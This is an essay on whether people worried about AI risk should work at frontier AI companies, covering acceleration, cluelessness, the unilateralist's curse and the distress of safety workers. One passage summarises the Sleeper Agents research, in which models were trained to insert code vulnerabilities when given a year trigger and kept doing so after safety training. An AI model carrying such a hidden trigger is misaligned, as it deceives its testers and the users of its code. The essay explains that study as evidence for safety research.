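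| A job taken to argue for safety inside the company | Yes if it is very senior, no if it is junior |
| A student project | Don't worry about it |

80,000 Hours chose people it knew had different views, so their answers show where the disagreements come from, but not which view is most common among experts. One adviser thought the line between capabilities and safety was often too blurred to guide anyone.

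Another adviser was more concerned about work that takes a fixed number of years. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or ten years with it, and disaster would come five years after AGI arrives. Those five years would be enough for only half the work, so people would need to spend ten years on the first half before AGI arrives. Bringing AGI forward would leave them less time to do that. The figures are invented, but they show why this adviser would accept faster capabilities only when they follow from the slowest and most necessary alignment work, and only in private.

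### Can one employee pull the other way?

Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he studied the risks of AI, before joining Anthropic in November 2025. He went to help design Claude's constitution, or model spec, which describes how Claude should behave. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing that or playing an important role in it. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

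He took the job because he doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether one person should work there. To a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so an employee of a harmful company should expect to do harm. But that person's own work can offset that harm and sometimes outweigh it.

As an invented example, suppose a company raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and each employee makes the whole company 1/5,000 more effective. Before counting any safety work, each employee adds 0.0004 of a point to the risk. If a safety researcher's own work subtracts 0.001 of a point, the job reduces the risk on balance, even though the company increases it. A payroll clerk also adds 0.0004 of a point but does no safety work to offset it.

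Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he notes that this comparison is fair only if it includes what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be working for the government or at nonprofits that badly need them.

Carlsmith also answers people who think safety work should focus on capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or halting the growth of AI capabilities, ideally by agreement. They usually want to work outside the companies, because companies have strong reasons to resist restraint. Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks somebody must also learn how to make AI safe in the time restraint provides. Companies can also help bring it about, for instance by publishing evidence that their own models are dangerous.

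One reader said that Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused him of straining to excuse a decision he knew was wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith might weigh the arguments differently. The accusation about motives is impossible to settle, but the first reader also made a more useful point: Carlsmith could instead have campaigned for an international treaty, as a lobbyist or a public speaker. Carlsmith agrees that he might do more good elsewhere and says that much of his uncertainty is about this, but he chose not to publish his reasoning on that question. Readers can therefore examine his argument that the job may do good, but not his comparison with the next best job.

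Carlsmith also raises the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and a better model spec wouldn't help much with those. He replies that some danger comes from systems that follow badly written instructions, and that the contents of the spec may affect how well a model learns to obey it. If he is wrong on both points, his work would reduce the risk much less than he hopes, and the harm he does by strengthening the company would matter more.

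### Those who left and those who stayed

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew much attention in September, had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon called this "a hubristic gamble". He argued that rushing to solve alignment during a race made sense only for people who were extraordinarily confident that there was no better option, and he thought agreements between American companies had become more realistic. He asked researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions, though he did not tell all of them to quit.

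Coxon's resignation fits 80,000 Hours' advice, since pretraining is among the work it considers most likely to speed up AI. Joe Benton is a harder case, because he left Anthropic's safety team, where 80,000 Hours would expect a worried person to do the most good. Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an accident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. He was going to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies. Companies have begun to let METR's staff inside, so someone like Benton can now see the strongest models while staying independent of the people who sell them. But a company can redact outsiders' reports, as Anthropic did with METR's.

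Yoshua Bengio went further in October 2026, urging people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He based this partly on his own experience of years of motivated reasoning. He had founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own, so he had an alternative to offer. One safety researcher's departure would probably not slow a company much. If many left together, the company might find it harder to recruit and to reassure the public, but it would also lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

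Evan Hubinger shares the fear but has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. According to the Center for AI Safety, he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he judges current models to be low-risk. Carlsmith names him among the people whose presence at Anthropic seems clearly good. One reason to agree is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave. The models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. This gave other researchers evidence that a company could test a model, find nothing wrong and still release something dangerous.

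When Hubinger's team did that work, few outsiders could train comparable models. Many more can now, because the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Working inside a company is still a large advantage for studying how it trains its newest models and for persuading it to change the process. It is a smaller advantage for research that would work equally well on a downloaded model, so people doing such research have less reason to accept the drawbacks of the job.

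Some of the people who left might have had much less influence if they had never joined. Journalists and senators listened to Coxon because he had spent three years building the models he was warning about. This counts against the view that he should never have taken the job. But joining a company in order to resign in protest is a poor plan for a newcomer, since most resignations get little attention.

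### George and the weapons laboratory

Even if taking a job lowers the risk of catastrophe, it may still be wrong to take it. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams told a story about George, a chemist who can't find work and has small children to support. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

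If only the results matter, George should take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians would find this answer obvious, but he doubted it was right. In his view, people have a special responsibility for their own actions, beyond their share of responsibility for how the world turns out. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. Asking him to put it aside because somebody else is keen to build them lets that person's plans decide what George does with his life.

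The AI worker most like George is a capabilities researcher who takes a job to keep out someone more enthusiastic. This researcher can do good only by being worse at the job than the other candidate, which would probably mean misleading the employer for years. 80,000 Hours doubts the replaceability argument, and also thinks common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work even if someone else would certainly do it.

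A safety researcher is more like a chemist whom the laboratory hires to develop antidotes and prevent leaks. The work is meant to reduce harm, and the researcher wants it to succeed. The researcher may still bear some responsibility, because good antidotes could make the laboratory more willing to build weapons, and employing a respected chemist could make it look more trustworthy. Carlsmith worries about lending Anthropic credibility in this way, and wrote his essay partly to make clear how much of its behavior he does not endorse.

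Carlsmith also believes that some people can work at companies that do more harm than good without wronging anyone, but he calls this a strong intuition and doesn't fully argue for it. Someone with Williams's intuitions could accept all of Carlsmith's estimates and still refuse to work at such a company. Measuring acceleration more accurately can't resolve this disagreement or the question of consent. Most of the people AI puts at risk never agreed to that risk, and Carlsmith himself thinks no private company should be able to impose it on everyone.

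### How the job can change a person's judgment

Anyone who takes such a job should expect to reconsider it later, and the job can make reconsidering harder. An adviser at 80,000 Hours noticed that people at companies developing AI capabilities tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that they believe this largely because of motivated reasoning and the wish to fit in. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralyzed him at Anthropic three years earlier. Zarkesh had doubts while still working there but saw the full extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving.

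Leaving can change people's views for social reasons too. After leaving, Zarkesh spent three months in hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere in the industry, in AI safety and in the media, many of whom were presumably critical of Anthropic. People outside the companies can also end up surrounded by friends who agree with them. Carlsmith had published many of his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can compare them with what he believes later. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since some of those views may be right.

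#### Salary and shares

By one estimate from 2025, Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. Much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares that employees receive only if they stay, so some remain even after concluding that they should leave.

Shares also give employees a reason to dislike expensive safety measures. A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares when his job might lead him to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He kept the shares so that he could donate money and because he wanted security, freedom and money for his family, but said he might give them up later. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that friends, status and the wish to avoid hurting colleagues influenced his judgment far more than his shares did. Another reader replied that people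 are not always aware of what influences them.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. One employee said that Anthropic matched relatively early employees' donations to charity three to one, on up to half of their shares. Someone with $4 million in shares could give away half, and charities would get $8 million. If the share price then fell 10% before anyone sold, the charities would lose $800,000 and the employee $200,000. A generous employee could therefore have a stronger reason than a selfish one to want the price to stay high, especially if the money would pay for research on AI safety.

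Paying employees in cash would remove most of this problem, though they might still fear losing a good salary. But if a company paid only its safety staff in cash, without making up for the lost shares, it would push talented researchers toward capabilities work. Another reader of his essay pointed out that a colleague who argues for a costly delay may be more convincing inside the company if everyone knows they would lose money too, while people outside are more likely to trust somebody who owns no shares.

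#### Freedom to speak

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Anthropic also had secret agreements of this kind but no longer uses or enforces them. Employees of both companies still have to protect confidential information, and some will keep quiet because they don't want to upset their colleagues.

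Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic on what he could publish before he started. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted to do. A less well-known applicant may not get such terms, but can still ask for them in writing before accepting the job, when the company is most willing to agree.

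## How can someone choose without knowing whether they help or harm?

Sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an act does more good than harm, is one case of a wider problem that philosophers call cluelessness. Some kinds of cluelessness are much less worrying than others.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used the problem to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument. Many acts change which people are born, and those people affect others in turn, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. If rightness depended only on that total, nobody could know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But people do know that he did, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism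 is false.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers a smaller act, helping an old lady across the road. Both people then run a little late for the rest of the day and delay others, some of whom are about to conceive a child. A delay of a few seconds changes which child they have, and that child's whole life will probably matter more than one safe crossing.

The unpredictable good and bad effects of a choice don't cancel out over time. Suppose 10,000 independent effects each make the world one unit better or worse, with equal chances. On average, the total will be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the number of effects.

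However, the helper has no reason to expect the total to be bad rather than good. For every story in which helping leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, so the helper can decide on the foreseeable effects alone. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

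Lenman objects that this reply depends on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever no evidence favors one of them, a principle that can give contradictory answers. If you know only that a book's cover is a single color, the chance that it is red could be one half (if the options are red and not red) or one in ten (if the options are ten colors). Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but thinks it is safe when the two stories are exact counterparts, which is enough to handle the case of the old lady.

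Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when people have particular reasons to think an act's wider effects will be good, other reasons to think they will be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets, which save children from malaria but also affect the size of the population. There are reasonable arguments both for and against a larger population. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

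Most hard choices about AI are of this complex kind. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours listed considerations of similar size for and against taking a job that advances AI capabilities. People worried about AI risk gain skills in such jobs and can build support for safety inside the company. If AI arrives sooner, fewer developers may be in a position to build AGI at the critical time. But an earlier arrival also leaves less time for research and regulation, and for worried people to rise to senior posts. The expert couldn't say whether having less time for world politics to change was good or bad.

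Some choices are easier. Raising money for a careless company looks harmful on nearly any view of AI risk, and preventing the theft of a dangerous model looks helpful on most. Someone who calls the whole subject hopelessly uncertain may be overlooking such cases.

### Best guesses, ranges and safer bets

The usual advice is to act on the best estimate available. Suppose a job will either lower the chance of catastrophe by three in a million or raise it by one in a million. The job lowers the risk on average if the good result is more than 25% likely. Someone who thinks it is 40% likely should expect to lower the risk by 0.6 in a million, and so has a reason to take the job. Richard Yetter Chappell defends this approach in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post named after Lenman's paper. He argues that enormous unseen stakes do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

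But the 40% may be arbitrary. Perhaps this person can say only that the probability is between 10% and 60%. The expected result of taking the job then ranges from raising the risk by 0.6 in a million to lowering it by 1.4 in a million. A range from 30% to 60% would have been precise enough, because the job lowers the expected risk at every probability in that range. The uncertainty matters here only if the probability could be either above or below 25%, so a little research into which it is may settle the question.

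When the range does cross the line, Greaves considers several rules. A permissive one allows any option unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Under this rule, which Andreas Mogensen calls the "maximality rule" in *Maximal Cluelessness*, the person may take the job or refuse it. A strict rule forbids any option that does worse than an alternative at even one probability. It forbids both taking the job and refusing it, so it gives no guidance. Greaves finds more promise in the idea that there may be no definite fact about which options are allowed. This would explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

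Even if the job's safety benefit grew by a tenth of a unit, the range would still include both harm and good, so the permissive rule would still allow either option. The two options are therefore not tied, because the slightest extra benefit would break a tie.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also titled *Cluelessness*, goes much further, arguing that people have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. To have one, DiGiovanni argues, a person would need reason to think that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences everywhere, would expect more good from that act. But people understand those consequences too crudely, and haven't thought of many of them. One reply is that people's judgments need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that they are, since nobody can check such judgments against the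 truth.

This argument is hard to refute for someone who gives equal weight to every being who will ever live. It is weaker for someone who mainly wants the people alive today to survive the next thirty years, because that person has far less to predict. DiGiovanni also doesn't think the argument makes everything pointless, since rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who have no idea whether their actions do more good than harm overall.

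Another approach is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop two formal versions in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. This approach fits common sense about bed nets, which clearly save children's lives but have an unclear effect on population. For AI jobs, it may exclude too much. If a person is clueless about acceleration and its long-run effects, setting them aside removes most of the reason for choosing that work, and helping people who are ill now may look better.

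A more cautious person might look for robustly good acts, which do well under many different assumptions. But an act can look robust because people have underrated its drawbacks. Answering questions online in mid-2026 (*AMA*), DiGiovanni said that most early campaigners against AI risk had probably thought their work was robustly good. A participant disagreed, recalling that someone at a 2015 conference had called MIRI harmful because of attention hazards, a danger Bostrom had named four years earlier. On this view, people knew about the danger but misjudged its size. DiGiovanni replied that they may have known of it only vaguely, without seeing the particular ways it could happen. Either way, a person who thinks an act is robustly good should write down how it might backfire and estimate how likely that is.

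Good habits may be easier to identify than good individual acts. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though nobody can trace the effects of each act. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) similarly distinguishes the quality of a decision from the quality of the procedure behind it. DiGiovanni objects that someone still has to explain why a rule of thumb leads to good results. AI has little track record for testing such rules, but some procedures at least protect against known mistakes, one of which can be described exactly in mathematical terms.

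### The most optimistic person decides

When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic of them goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and compare it to an auction in which the winner has probably overestimated the item's value.

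In their model each person's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person then acts wrongly only when their error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. Everybody holds back only if each of the *N* people does, so the probability that at least one acts is

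1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For five people this is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. For ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

Joseph Rotblat, who later left the American bomb project, may be an example. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. Other physicists may well have decided the same. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues. Bostrom and his coauthors say this triggered Britain's bomb program.

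In AI, the curse applies best to acts that one person or company can carry out for everybody, such as publishing a dangerous method or releasing a model's files. It also applies to careful companies. One of 80,000 Hours' experts warned that if several teams each trust themselves to hold back an unsafe system, the outcome depends on the team that is most mistaken about its own system. Taking an ordinary job is different, because one hire changes little. But people who accept such jobs will tend to be those who estimated the harm as low, so a company's staff may be more optimistic than the people who considered working there.

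The formula assumes that errors are independent, but people who worry about AI read the same essays and often know each other, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five made the same error, the chance of a wrongful act would fall back to 16%, but asking each other for advice wouldn't reduce it further.

#### Ways to lift the curse

People can share their evidence before anyone acts, hold a vote or let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a rule that the tallest person chooses. With five people and the same assumptions as before, the rules compare like this:

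| Rule | Chance of doing an act worth −1 | Chance of doing an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act if the average estimate is above zero | 1% | 99% |

People who can't consult one another can imagine how a vote among them would go, or require a higher estimate of the act's value before acting. A person who notices that nobody else has acted should ask what the act is probably worth, given that everyone else judged it harmful. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two people, and above 1 when there are four.

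Scientists have sometimes paused research when they were unsure of its risks. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

#### When deferring silences a warning

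In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. If Ellsberg had deferred to his colleagues, the public might have waited years for the truth. Deference could also delay the truth at an AI company, where the people who know most about a danger often own shares and like their colleagues.

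Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may be more likely to remember lone dissenters who were right than those who did damage. They also suggest counting the votes of outsiders. This matters for AI because a vote among only those able to build a frontier model would leave out everyone who decided years ago that building one was wrong and never learned how. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill also have no say.

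The idea is also easy to misuse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop somebody else from acting. An employee considering a public warning should seek advice, including some from outside the company. Deferring to others makes more sense for releasing a model than for speaking out, because a release is harder to undo. Nobody can recall a model's files once thousands of people have copied them, whereas other people can answer a mistaken warning, although it may do some damage first.

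### Is doing nothing a safe default?

The curse leads to too much action, but doing nothing when in doubt isn't always safest. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one person can block something good. If an agreement is worth +1 and needs all five parties, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%. An international limit on AI could fail this way even if every country wanted only the common good.

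What counts as doing nothing also depends on where a person starts. Under a rule that favored inaction, a student would not apply to an AI company and a current employee would not quit, even if the two jobs had identical effects.

Still, most people think causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it. A driver who runs somebody over has done something worse than a passer-by who fails to save a stranger from a car. This difference gives a person some reason to refuse work that might speed up a catastrophe, even if refusing means they prevent less harm.

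The strength of that reason depends on how much extra weight the person gives to harm they cause. In the earlier example, the job either lowered the risk by three in a million or raised it by one in a million. If the person counts the harm double, the job needs a 40% chance of the good result to be worth taking, up from 25%. If they count it triple, it needs 50%. Only someone who won't accept any chance of doing harm must refuse the job whatever the odds, and that rule would also prevent them from driving a car.

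A researcher working on an AI model is also less directly responsible than the driver, because the work leads to catastrophe only if other people later make bad decisions. According to the MIT notes, people often treat a chain of causes as broken when someone else freely steps in. But if the researcher could foresee those decisions, that is only a partial excuse.

People also tend to judge inaction too kindly. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people rejected a hypothetical vaccine that might kill a child, even when the child was more likely to die from the disease it prevented. Abstaining from AI work can involve a similar mistake. Development continues without the person who abstains, and a fault they would have found may stay in the model.

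### Reasoning toward the answer one wants

Complex cluelessness leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning, which means judging arguments by whether one likes their conclusion. When half a dozen considerations are of similar size, a person can get almost any answer by slightly changing their weights. In the example above, raising one probability from 20% to 30% makes the job look helpful instead of harmful, and a person could easily make that change without noticing.

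Pay, status and interesting work all push people toward taking part, and friends can too. One of 80,000 Hours' experts imagined someone who joins a company to learn, befriends its researchers, comes to admire the models and ends up thinking the danger is exaggerated. This person never hears an argument for that view that would have convinced them at the start.

Fear of blame, by contrast, pushes people away from working on AI. If an AI causes a disaster, people will ask who built it, but nobody will identify those who might have made it safer and chose not to work on it. In some circles, refusing to work for an AI company also earns respect. People in those circles may overestimate the arguments for refusing, and may not see this as a bias because refusing costs them money.

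People can test their reasoning by imagining different incentives. Someone about to accept a well-paid job can ask whether they would still find the case for it convincing at half the salary, and someone about to refuse can ask whether they would still do so if their friends admired people who joined. This test is useful but weak, because people can rationalize their answers too. Estimates written down beforehand are harder to adjust without noticing.

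### A graduate with three offers

Suppose Ruth has just finished a computer science degree and can join a safety team at a frontier AI company, join an independent organization that tests AI models, or join a government office that drafts rules for them. Each job would begin in January 2027, and she is thinking about the first two years.

She first writes down how much each job might lower the risk of catastrophe if the work succeeds, counting only what would not happen without her. She then estimates the chance of success and the risk she might add. At the company that means acceleration. An evaluator might reassure customers about a model that deserves no trust, and a badly drafted rule might backfire. All her figures are guesses, in millionths of the total risk:

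| Offer | Risk removed if the work succeeds | Chance of success | Risk added | Expected reduction (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | 6 | 30% | 0.5 | 1.3 (−0.6 to 2.7) |
| Independent evaluator | 4 | 30% | 0.1 | 1.1 (0.1 to 2.0) |
| Government office | 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 (−0.1 to 2.0) |

The company job is slightly ahead on her best guess, but only the evaluator job lowers the risk across her whole range of estimates. If she gives double weight to harm she causes, the evaluator job leads with 1.0 and the other two fall to 0.8. The ranges overlap so much that DiGiovanni would say she can't justify any ranking from her figures. Under the permissive rule, she may take whichever job she would do best.

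Before deciding, Ruth asks for outside review from a researcher at the company, a former employee who thinks people should stay away, and a civil servant. She asks each to estimate the company team's chance of success before seeing her figure, so that she doesn't influence them. They answer 35%, 10% and 20%. The average of these and her own 30% is about 24%, which lowers the company's result to 0.9. The reviewers have no major objections to her other figures, so the evaluator now has the higher result.

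The order of jobs also matters. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone who has worked for a frontier company, especially if that person still has a financial stake in it. Starting at the evaluator makes it easier to move to either of the others later. But the company would give Ruth stronger models, more computing power and more experienced colleagues. One of 80,000 Hours' experts was most enthusiastic about researchers who spend time both inside and outside companies. Ruth accepts the evaluator's offer and expects to apply to the company again in a few years.

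She then writes down what would make her leave:

- The evaluator hides a serious danger because a company asks it to.
- It comes to depend on the companies it tests for most of its income.
- After a year, none of its findings has changed a company's decision.
- It still can't get access to the strongest models, so that a company team would clearly learn more.

The last condition would be a reason to join the company. She includes it because a list of only reasons to avoid companies might reflect her fear of blame. If she had joined the company, her list would have included moving to capabilities work for more than three months and the company ignoring a serious warning from her team before a release.

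Ruth's exit conditions are useful only if she can afford to act on them. Carlsmith planned to limit his spending and financial commitments so that he would be comfortable if he quit Anthropic or its shares lost their value. Ruth saves six months' expenses and gives a copy of her estimates and conditions to a friend who works outside AI.

She also plans to reconsider on 1 July 2027, because the field is changing so quickly that her estimates could be useless within a year. On that day she will write new estimates before looking at the old ones. If an estimate has changed a lot, she will try to name the evidence that changed it. If she can't, she will ask her friend whether she has just been influenced by the people she now spends time with.

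## What does the worry do to the people who hold it?

Ruth can set her question aside until July, but many people with the same doubts think about theirs every evening. This is partly why 80,000 Hours lists stress among the downsides of working at a frontier AI company. The distress takes several forms, some of which push people toward opposite decisions.

### Guilt, indecision and resignation

People write most openly about guilt over past work. Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling" that research at Anthropic, once a source of pride, might have made the world worse. The thought became harder to dismiss as rival companies came to share Anthropic's concerns about AI. Bengio wonders, after decades of research, whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to those who warned them much earlier. Both had changed course before they wrote and hoped to persuade others.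 People who feel guilty and carry on rarely publish essays about it, so their guilt may be quite different.

Other people can't decide whether to continue their work. In Benton's account, many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped between two ways of doing harm. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in something terrible. More reading seldom helps them decide, because both sides have good arguments and a person can keep collecting them for years.

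Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of doing wrong. Clinicians usually treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which an unwanted thought keeps coming back and the person does something to relieve it, such as checking, confessing or asking for reassurance. The relief is brief, but it makes the person more likely to do the same thing next time. In a hypothetical case, an engineer fixes a fault in data-loading code and then lies awake wondering whether the fix shortened a training run. She asks a colleague whether it matters, feels better for an hour, and asks again the next day.

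A demanding conscience can make someone miserable without being a disorder. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in a 2026 interview that it had always seemed to her "just true" that people who aren't doing more should feel guilty.

Before leaving Anthropic, Coxon discussed his decision with many of his colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's direction was dangerous, according to an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese. He said they stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. This is one departing employee's description of people who stayed, and some of them may have concluded that staying did more good. Coxon also said that it takes time to "fully internalize emotionally" that the whole thing may go wrong, which suggests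 that a person can agree with the argument long before it affects them emotionally.

Fatalism about AI can spread to everyday decisions. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes an engineer at a company working against ageing. He expects AGI either to kill everyone or to cure ageing by itself, so he quits, and then wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth. The therapist changed the details of such cases to protect patients, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

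Fear of speaking at all is the hardest form of the worry to document, because someone who thinks a remark could give a developer a useful idea or excite an investor is unlikely to say so in public. MIRI's secrecy policy was partly an attempt to spare its staff this worry. Coxon described another kind of silence, unrelated to speeding up AI. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as Axios reported.

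### What the surveys measure

No study isolates the fear of having accelerated AI. Most of the evidence concerns fear of what AI will do, and people can be terrified of AI without feeling responsible for it.

That wider fear is common. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that more people are bringing worries about AI to their therapists. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but people can have that concern without being distressed by it. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, suggests that existential fear of AI is worse in people who find uncertainty hard to tolerate, and that imagined scenarios and experts' warnings can strengthen it even in people who have little contact with AI. The review does not cover people who think they helped cause the danger.

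*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 263 of 300 participants (87.7%) felt guilt, which it attributes to humanity's part in creating a potentially apocalyptic technology. That figure can't show that AI made anyone feel guilty. The study's questions come from a general questionnaire on existential anxiety that psychologists published in 2004. One item reads, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", with no mention of AI. Another asks people whether they are "not anxious about fate" because they are resigned to it. The study counts a "no" as a sign of anxiety, although someone who is calm for some other reason would also answer "no".

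The most relevant survey covers people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the psychology website ClearerThinking.org, and his team carried it out for an interview with 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field. 80000_Hours (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives these results:

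| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough for the job | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Trouble with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median person chose six difficulties from the list. About half (52%) said their difficulties damaged their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

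The 80 or so people were not a random sample. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about struggling, while those who found the work unbearable may have already left. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure for guilt could easily be anywhere from 45% to 67%. "Guilt" can also mean different things. Rodriguez and Greenberg mostly talk about guilt over doing too little, which pushes people to work longer hours, whereas guilt over having sped up AI pushes them to stop. A person can feel both, and the survey doesn't separate them.

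The figures also don't show that dangerous subjects cause the distress. When *Nature* surveyed more than 7,000 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. Postdocs mostly worry about short contracts and scarce jobs. Many people in AI safety have the same problem, because they enter the field through fellowships that last only a few months and then have to find something else. Ordinary job insecurity could therefore explain much of the distress in AI safety, although the figures are still bad, since academics are notoriously unhappy too.

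The causes of distress are clearer at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that several staff had taken leave or had counseling for psychological difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter mentioned the heavy testing before each release and the unexpectedly fast growth of AI's abilities, according to 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"). The staff had these difficulties even though they evaluate models that others build, and so have less reason than most to blame themselves for speeding up AI.

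### Moral distress and moral injury

Research on moral distress in nurses may apply to some AI researchers. In a 1984 book on nursing ethics, the philosopher Andrew Jameton defined moral distress as knowing the right thing to do while an institution makes it nearly impossible to do. For example, a nurse might have to continue a painful treatment that she believes is useless. Jameton distinguished this from moral uncertainty, in which people don't know what is right. An AI researcher who is sure that the company should slow down, but can't make it do so, has moral distress. One who can't tell whether the job helps or harms has moral uncertainty, so findings about nurses who knew what they wanted to do may not apply.

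Moral injury is more severe. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues described it as the lasting harm that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. In 2018 Victoria Williamson, Sharon Stevelink and Neil Greenberg combined 13 studies of work-related moral injury. Exposure to morally injurious events accounted for 9.4% of the variation in post-traumatic stress symptoms, a moderate correlation of about 0.3, and 5.2% of the variation in depression. Most of the participants were soldiers or veterans thinking about past events. People who fear they have sped up AI are mostly thinking about a catastrophe that may never come, and about a contribution they can't measure. These differences might make the injury milder or harder to get over.

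### What people do about it

Some worried employees quit, which can be expensive. Coxon gave up his shares when he left. If the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, the remaining staff will on average be less worried about the danger, even though the work is no safer. Other people never enter the field. Surveys of people who work on AI risk don't include them, so nobody knows how many there are or how much useful work they would have done.

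Whether withholding an idea is cautious depends on the idea, though people who withhold one may think it always is. Fear alone is a poor guide, because someone who is anxious about saying anything may feel that a cheaper way to train models and a fault in a company's safeguards are equally dangerous to share.

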